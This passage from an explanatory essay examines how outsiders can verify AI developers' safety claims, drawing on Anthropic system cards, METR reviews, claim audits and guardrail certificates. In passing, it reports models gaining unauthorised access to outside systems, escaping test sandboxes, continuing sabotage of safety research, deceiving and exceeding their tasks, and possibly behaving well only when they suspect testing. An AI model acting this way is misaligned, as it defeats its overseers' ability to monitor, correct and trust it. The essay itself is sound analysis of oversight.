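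Where possible, aligning the expert's interests with the listener's works better. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have a reason to take strong cases, and doctors who may be sued have a reason to be careful. People feared that the Y2K bug would crash computers at the start of 2000, and Guerrero also recalls a story that the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from it were on a plane at midnight. These arrangements work only if outsiders can observe the result, and a badly chosen result can backfire, as when executives commit fraud to reach the share price that triggers their bonus.

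Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts that records their credentials, past results and any history of misleading people. A court or a journalist could pick a hundred suitable experts at random and see how their opinions split, which would prevent either side from choosing the few who agree with it. Guerrero admits that the database wouldn't make experts sincere and would help less where they all share a bias. It also wouldn't help much with the dam, because a hundred randomly chosen engineers couldn't read the owner's instruments.

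### Lies that a biased source avoids

Biased sources can still be reliable about some things. In the essay *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. The liberal should believe the report because, although Fox may slant its coverage, inventing a massacre would cause a far greater scandal.

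Alexander's example from the other side is a *Washington Post* article that suggested Abraham Lincoln was a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. Part of its evidence that Lincoln regularly read Marx was that Lincoln read a newspaper that published Marx. Most of the article's sentences were literally true, but the article was badly misleading. A conservative who noticed this could still believe the *Post*'s report that nobody had rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution had examined that question, while hardly anybody had checked the Lincoln story.

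What experts avoid saying can be informative too. Alexander thinks that academics discourage research linking immigrants in Sweden to crime, but observes that criminologists haven't signed a petition denying the link. If even biased experts won't sign a statement they know is false, climate scientists' signed statements on human-caused warming are good evidence for it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the basic idea, and in *On Bounded Distrust* he lists what makes the Yankee Stadium report believable. The report states specific physical facts, people would quickly find out if it were false, and the embarrassment would outweigh the value of the story. It also goes against Fox's interest, since Fox opposes gun control. If there were no footage and the report came from a channel that would welcome the story, Mowshowitz's confidence would fall from near certainty to about 95%.

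But Mowshowitz thinks Alexander describes rules that sources mostly followed in 1995 and no longer do. Alexander writes that everyone knows where the lines are. Mowshowitz replies that he doesn't, that the lines have moved in the past five years, and that people who feel sure of them often disagree with one another. Alexander concedes that reading the lines is a hard skill, that he could be wrong about them, and that people without the skill may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything.

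A source may also decide that one lie is worth losing its whole reputation, which Mowshowitz calls a "One Time". A company that would lose $100 million in future business if caught won't lie to gain $1 million, but it might lie to save a product worth $1 billion. Past honesty about small matters is therefore poor evidence of honesty about a large one, just as Jia Tan's two years of useful changes were poor evidence that later changes would be safe.

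The idea is still better than assigning each source a single level of trust. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *How to Bounded Distrust* applies it to people as well as news organisations, asking how each is likely to depart from the truth. A newcomer who doesn't know a source's habits that well can still ask Mowshowitz's more basic questions about how soon a lie would be discovered and what the consequences would be.

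### How a false claim could come to light

The answers depend on the kind of claim. The dam owner might make four kinds, all of which can also appear in AI developers' published safety documents.

| Kind of claim | What the dam owner might say | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The sensors recorded no movement last year." | The sensor records, if somebody leaks them or a court demands them |
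| Procedure | "An engineer inspects the dam every week." | Inspection logs, and the staff who would have seen the inspections |
| Intention | "We would lower the reservoir if the sensors showed danger." | The owner's behaviour, if the sensors ever do show danger |
| Future outcome | "The dam will hold this spring." | The dam's collapse |

When a dam's owner makes a specific factual claim, the claim is already true or false, and a record may contradict it if the owner is lying. But the owner may be able to alter or delete that record. Vague claims are also risky to trust, because no record can contradict "the dam is performing well".

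False claims about procedures are often more likely to be exposed, because more people know the truth and each missed inspection gives someone another chance to notice. If 50 employees know that the inspections don't take place and each has an independent 2% chance of saying so within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only two know, it is about 4%. But a procedure can take place as described and still be useless, so the town also needs a reason to think that weekly inspections would find a crack.

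Lies about intentions are much harder to expose. The sensors may never show danger, and if they do, the owner can leave the reservoir full and say that circumstances changed. A listener should therefore give little weight to a bare promise and more to anything that would penalize or prevent breaking it, such as a contract or a valve that the town controls. In some of Erlei's markets, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. When customers could see the goal, many experts who chose one that benefited both sides won business from selfish experts, and the markets became much more efficient. The gain disappeared when the goals were hidden. The customers could rely on what they saw because the experimenters guaranteed it, and Erlei suggests that outside the laboratory, such disclosures might need regulation to be credible.

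Anyone can eventually check a claim about the future against what happened, but often too late for the people who relied on it. A good outcome may also be weak evidence. Suppose the owner says the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, but the true chance might be 1 in 50. The dam has a 99% chance of surviving ten years if the owner is right and an 82% chance if the higher figure is right. Ten years without a collapse therefore favour the owner's figure by only 1.2 to 1, about as much as the heater maker's word favoured the heater. A collapse in any one year would favour the higher figure by 20 to 1, but the owner could still call it bad luck.

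## What outsiders can check in an AI developer's safety claims

AI developers make the same kinds of claims about their models as the dam owner makes about the dam, and often combine several in one sentence. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new language model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026) describes the model's tests and safeguards in more than 300 pages and rates both versions' "alignment risk" as very low. Alignment risk is roughly the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

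For the first 16 days, the card's summary gave the rating as "low". Anthropic then corrected it to "very low" to match a later section. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch but could not have determined from the card's test results which rating was right.

### What "very low risk" rests on

The rating combines claims that different people could check.

| Kind of claim | Example from the June 2026 card | Who could check it |
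|---|---|---|
| Test result | Mythos 5 did worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on two tests of evading monitoring | Anyone with the models, the tests and the exact settings |
| Procedure | Anthropic monitored the model's behaviour during training | Staff, or an outsider who may read the records |
| Judgement about untested situations | The model is unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead it to undermine research | Nobody directly, though outsiders can assess the argument |
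| Forecast | Releasing the model won't add significantly to the overall risk | Anyone, but perhaps only after the harm is done |

Some test results contain errors that no outsider could find, even though test results look like the easiest claims to check. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered it had run this test on several types of processor, which affected the scores. When it repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from the published 42 times to 61 times.

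Claims about procedure can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed some records. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed records contained a fourth incident, which nobody could have found by reading what the company had published.

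The safety argument depends mostly on the developer's judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers all its models, supports its rating of alignment risk with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. If they can act covertly, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen any sabotage is much weaker evidence that there was none. Outsiders need no private information to see that the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities, but they can't tell whether that claim is true.

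Small forecasts are more useful to outsiders than the big one, because they come true or fail sooner. In June, Anthropic expected models' awareness of being tested to become more important in future assessments. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the models Anthropic released in November more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic was right, although the trend was already visible in June.

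Several documents with the same rating may also contain only one full assessment between them. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The June card kept that rating because Mythos 5 seemed similar to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compared that model with Fable 5. Readers should count these as one full assessment and two judgements that the next model was not much riskier.

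The rating rose to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The rating therefore also reflects Anthropic's confidence in its own arguments, and outsiders cannot measure that confidence.

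### How many claims pass a check

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, audited 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It scored each claim on a six-part reproducibility rubric to see whether an outsider could validate it using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test. A claim that a model "rarely" helps with dangerous requests could have all three problems if the developer didn't define "rarely", explain how it graded the answers or release the requests.

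Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. Even if the sample were random, the true share of verifiable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The audit also measured only whether outsiders could check the claims, so some verifiable claims may be false, and many of the other 79% may be accurate.

A larger audit suggests that safety claims are less well supported than others. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a project that tests models. Mahule rated 38.1% of all claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. These figures are not directly comparable with Chaudhury's 21%, because a claim can have good published support even if outsiders cannot repeat the test.

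Reviewers can also check a document's summary against its details without having access to the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises such a review by a Norwegian research organisation. The reviewers compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal tools, private grading methods, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Similar practices were common at the other companies. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has seen test answers during training).

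Simula mainly criticizes Anthropic for quietly reporting declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Its most striking example is that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Simula's summary omits the important detail that the testers started each task with a record of the model already sabotaging the research, and measured how often it continued. Anthropic reasonably argued that this made the result less dangerous, but a model that continues sabotage is still a problem if an attacker or a malfunction can start it.

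The reviewers also wrote that the model had become less effective at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The card's results are more mixed. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one outside test but scored between two earlier models on others. Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic had changed this two days after publishing the card, so that a different model would answer such requests. Reviews of system cards therefore need spot checks too, but these are easy when the reviewer and the company are describing the same public document.

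### What a model's behaviour in tests can establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a developer couldn't settle whether its safety claims are true by publishing all its tests. Their main premise is that a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing can give exactly the same answers as a model without one. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has some ability, or measure its bias, but they can't prove that it has no hidden goal.

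Anthropic's tests of its own models show why a developer's safety results can be hard to interpret. The company gave the models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, but Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%. Better training could explain the drop. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, and if it behaved well only when it was suspicious, that could explain the drop too.

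Tests cannot prove that a model has no dangerous hidden goal, but they can still provide evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and that a model without one would always pass the tests. If a model with such a goal would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, and if it would always pass, the chance stays at 10%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the model can hide its goals, and a model that can hide them might also hide this ability.

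Developers can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities or goals during testing. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on successful attempts at evading monitoring, so that it couldn't easily fail on purpose, and then tested it again. Anthropic also repeated some tests while suppressing the internal signals linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Neither method rules out hidden goals, but both make a passing result more informative. Tests can also fall short for more ordinary reasons. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that tight deadlines can lower the quality of tests, and that they may not cover situations such as extremely long conversations.

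Another premise, that governments now demand proof of these hidden properties, is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, agreements and voluntary frameworks with the access outside evaluators usually get, but they accept that a company can often comply by publishing documents and assessing itself. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and acknowledge that their ratings are partly judgements about what evaluators ought to be able to see. The gap they describe is real where officials or the public treat such documents as proof, but the laws often require less than that.

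Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal workings too. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the alarms would be false. A probe trained on known examples of deception might also miss an unfamiliar kind. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose using three methods together, and asking developers for narrower claims if that fails.

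A developer can also argue that risk is low without proving that a model has no hidden goals. If monitors would catch sabotage in time, even a badly motivated model might do little damage. Two of the eight claims in Anthropic's risk report are that the company is likely, or at least somewhat likely, to limit catastrophic harm from such a model. To check such an argument, outsiders would need to test the monitors as well as the model.

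### Proof that a safeguard ran

Cryptography can make some claims about procedure checkable. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It lets a developer prove that an answer passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe or false content. The proof works as follows:

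1. The developer loads the guardrail, whose code is public, into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The enclave computes a fingerprint of the code, much like the fingerprint of a PGP key.
2. The developer adds the agent, whose design can stay secret. The guardrail screens what goes into and out of it.
3. When the agent answers, the enclave issues a signed certificate containing the code's fingerprint and another computed from the user's message and the answer.
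4. The user computes both fingerprints independently, compares them with the certificate, and checks the signature using a key published by the maker of the enclave.

The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the certificate 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Most answers and checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The server they needed cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for a basic one.

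Users must still trust the enclave's maker, which in this experiment was Amazon, and any outside services the agent relies on. They must also trust that the code has no flaw that would let the agent bypass the guardrail. Most importantly, the guardrail has to work. Llama Guard 3, one of those Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content and let through 89% of safe content. If 5% of an agent's answers were unsafe and the guardrail performed equally well on them, about 2.6% of the answers that got through would still be unsafe, each with a valid certificate. A dishonest developer could get more unsafe answers through by studying the public code and training the agent to evade the guardrail. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety.

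Certificates also cover only the answers for which someone requests them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had processed 133 million contractor chats without its biological weapons filters. Certificates for ordinary customers' chats would not have exposed this, because the filters were missing from the contractor chats.

### Statements that cost the company something

Where outsiders can't check a claim, they can consider what the company would lose by making it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

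Cancelling a release costs money, so the announcement is good evidence that the model did badly. It also gives outsiders some reason to believe OpenAI when it says that another model has passed. If makers had called only 40% of unsafe heaters safe, instead of 80%, the heater maker's assurance would have raised the newcomer's credence from 0.70 to 0.85, not 0.74. But outsiders can't work out from a single cancelled release what percentage of unsafe models OpenAI calls safe. The cancellation may also have cost the company less than it seems, since few customers would want to pay for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

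In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing, a document for potential investors, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Two months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross the threshold, because AI hadn't yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The two statements are compatible, since expected acceleration can also meet the threshold, but they leave very different impressions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses how Anthropic's November system card treats the subject under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

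Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, which makes the filing more credible than a blog post. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that regulators and litigants may now compare the safety documents required by state laws with what a company tells investors and customers. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their statements consistent, and outsiders can look for contradictions without seeing the model.

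California also penalises some false statements directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that invented a test result would probably break the law, but one that sincerely and reasonably rated a risk as "very low" would not, even if the rating proved badly wrong.

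The penalty is also small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. In the heater example, where makers gained up to $20 million by lying, a $1 million fine would deter only one liar in twenty even if the state caught them all. False safety claims would also be hard to catch. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing consumer and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about AI training data, and claims about catastrophic risk are at least as technical. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Seth and Sankarapu, lawmakers then kept that bill's subject but dropped its requirement for outside safety assessments.

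Admissions of danger can also serve a company's interests. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Fable* compares Anthropic's announcement that a model was too dangerous for the public to the showman P. T. Barnum's tactics, and complains that the company put the model on sale two months later. Anthropic actually sold a newer model with extra safeguards, but it is still reasonable to suspect that the announcement was publicity. An investor may read "our AI is speeding up our research" as a promise of profit, and a customer may read "too dangerous to release" as "very capable". A company that gains from such statements might make them whether or not it believed them.

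It is less obvious what Anthropic gained by admitting that it had left filters off or missed an incident, since these admissions make the company look careless without making its models look powerful. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. The disclosures made him moderately more positive about Anthropic, on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst. Outsiders can't check that assumption, and a company that wanted to appear candid could admit small failures while hiding a large one.

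### Whether system cards will get worse

Even if today's system cards are fairly honest, the pressure to mislead will grow as models become more dangerous. A company whose model poses little risk can say so truthfully, but if the risk rises, it has to mislead more to keep giving the same reassurance. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, and a delay will hurt the company more if competitors are close behind. The company may then want to hide the size of the risk from the public, foreign governments and even its own employees.

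Scrutiny may become harder for other reasons too. If AI speeds up research, companies will have more technical secrets and guard them more closely, and outsiders will have less time to study each document before the danger it describes arrives. Companies may test early versions of a model instead of the one they release. They may also let AI write the documents when it is just good enough for people to rely on it but still makes serious mistakes.

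By June 2026, Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company could no longer use them to show that the model was below the level of concern. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of productivity, some of which it withheld for competitive reasons. METR pointed out that an earlier rating of the same risk had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A stronger model can thus make the evidence harder to check even if nobody intends to mislead. In April, Anthropic wrote that some of its errors with Mythos Preview reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

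The documents could also improve for other reasons. AI could repeat experiments and read far more test records than people can. Companies may put more work into system cards as more depends on them, and governments, rivals and the public will have stronger reasons to look for mistakes. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August when it could have defended the lower one, but it was still able to release its next model. A better test will come when an honest rating would require a company to hold back a model.

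Outside critics can affect whether developers disclose their errors. In the June card, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed some of the model's written reasoning to the training process. A model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. A competitor that has disclosed no such error may have avoided it, made it and kept quiet, or never checked. If critics blame only the company that reported the error, they give every developer a reason to leave such errors out of the next card. They would learn more by asking the other developers whether they made the same mistake.

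## Relying on outside evaluators of AI companies

Readers of a system card can't see most of the evidence behind it, but an outside evaluator sometimes can. A reader who relies on the evaluator trusts its judgement instead of the developer's. This is better only if the evaluator would find and report problems that the developer would miss or leave out.

To catch and report a problem, an evaluator needs access to the evidence, the competence to recognise the problem, enough independence to be willing to report it, and the freedom to publish. Suppose the newcomer is again 70% sure that a gas heater is safe, then learns that an evaluator has approved it. The evaluator approves every safe heater, and rejects an unsafe one only if all four conditions hold. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the evaluator will catch 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of unsafe heaters, and its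 approval should raise the newcomer's confidence to 87%. If the evaluator gets enough access only 30% of the time, and the other conditions still hold 90% of the time, it will catch about 22% of unsafe heaters. Its approval should then raise the newcomer's confidence only to 75%, compared with 74% after the maker's own assurance.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has examined Anthropic's safety claims repeatedly. The table compares four of its assessments.

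| Date and subject | What METR saw | What the public couldn't see | METR on the evidence | METR on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to its questions | Small technical passages, which METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold | Mostly adequate, with three significant problems | Agreed that the risk was very low |
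| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Clearly presented, but too weak for several of the supporting claims | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | An unpublished supplement, the questions from a staff survey, some monitoring results | No blacked-out passages, but much of the evidence stayed internal | Inadequate | Agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence |
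| November 2026: how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data over 11 weeks, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Open to several interpretations | METR's own estimate: progress about twice as fast as before |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Several of the assumptions concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the kind of problem Anthropic later reported in its June 2026 card. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then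 revised parts of its report, a correction that readers of the published version could not have prompted.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

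Before the report or the review came out, Anthropic also fixed many of the problems METR had raised. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems, and the published one listed three. The fixes improved the report, but they also meant that readers saw a stronger case than Anthropic had first made. In 2026, METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and recommended that people read the review of the original.

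The first of these pairs was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which it thought might have missed bad behaviour because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and was more confident in it because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

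### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, even though it found the evidence for this conclusion inadequate. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

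METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Employees also read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

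Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers was a lopsided procedure. If some employees misread the question in each direction, it would correct the mistakes that overstate the risk and leave the ones that understate it.

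METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

Anthropic's argument had a gap that better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dangerously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. By November, METR had found that Anthropic's newer models were speeding up the company's research mainly by assisting people.

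METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the original report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

A reader who had read only Anthropic's report should therefore have been less sure of the conclusion than Anthropic was. But someone who had also read METR's review had good reason to believe it, and in one respect better reason than in October 2025. METR's review that October relied largely on information from Anthropic, so an error in that information could have misled them both. In May, METR's agreement rested largely on evidence Anthropic hadn't supplied, so it was closer to a second opinion.

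However, months of uneventful public use can't justify releasing a model, because that evidence isn't available until after the release. It also reveals little about stronger models. METR's review didn't apply to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already given to selected partners in April.

Anthropic had the right to veto the May review altogether. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way. That permission made the veto less dangerous because a company, like a seller hiding test results, gains little by suppressing a review that everybody knows took place.

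### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for itself how AI was affecting the pace of Anthropic's AI R&D, instead of reviewing the company's answer. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They saw test scores for unreleased models, and data on computing power, staffing and Anthropic's own use of AI.

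METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's final range is rightly wider, because that interval doesn't cover the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests.

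METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was a guess. The staff's own accounts were hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the company as a whole is progressing only twice as fast, either the employees are exaggerating or most of the extra work isn't speeding up the models' progress. Both are plausible, which is another reason to doubt the survey of 16 employees.

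On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report had said about the subject. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the report's public and private versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

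The difference matters because Anthropic's safety threshold was a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Someone who reads "not yet" will conclude that the company is below the line, when "just under 2, and possibly over" means that it may have crossed it. The public statement was defensible as a report of the central estimate, so a fine for false statements would not have deterred it. Only someone who had read both versions could point out what the public one left out.

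### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing.

METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't weigh this evidence or compare it with other sources, so METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal on such important questions.

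Relying on an evaluator's judgement is riskier than relying on its report of a fact. If METR writes that a test score rose by a certain amount, the main worry is dishonesty or a careless error. When the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest and careful evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion. METR reported disagreement within its own team.

Readers should be least sure about future progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, but readers can't confirm it without seeing the unpublished evidence.

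Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

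This is a reasonable argument against publication, since competitors would copy a technique that makes AI research faster. It is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence in confidence to people who don't build AI. In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, again citing competitors, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial sensitivity doesn't prevent confidential disclosure, and asked for a private copy by December 11.

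Anthropic could fairly worry that showing the data to members of parliament would lead to leaks, and the members may not be able to interpret it. A second technical reviewer would be a better choice on both counts. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, already works with Anthropic on model safety. If it read the same evidence as METR and independently reached the same view, the public would no longer depend on METR's interpretation alone.

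### Who pays and who grants access

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It runs on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money, it doesn't need any one company's fees.

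An outside evaluator needs access, which a company can refuse. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies could withdraw at any point and for any reason. They could also redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Under these rules, even an evaluator that never softens its findings can give too favourable a picture. If half of all reviews would be critical, and companies withdrew from half of the critical ones, only a third of the published reviews would be critical.

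Anthropic has since given METR better access and more freedom to report. In October 2026, under an arrangement separate from the November assessment, it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of material, such as customer data and some details of its models' design. But evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may gradually come to share their views.

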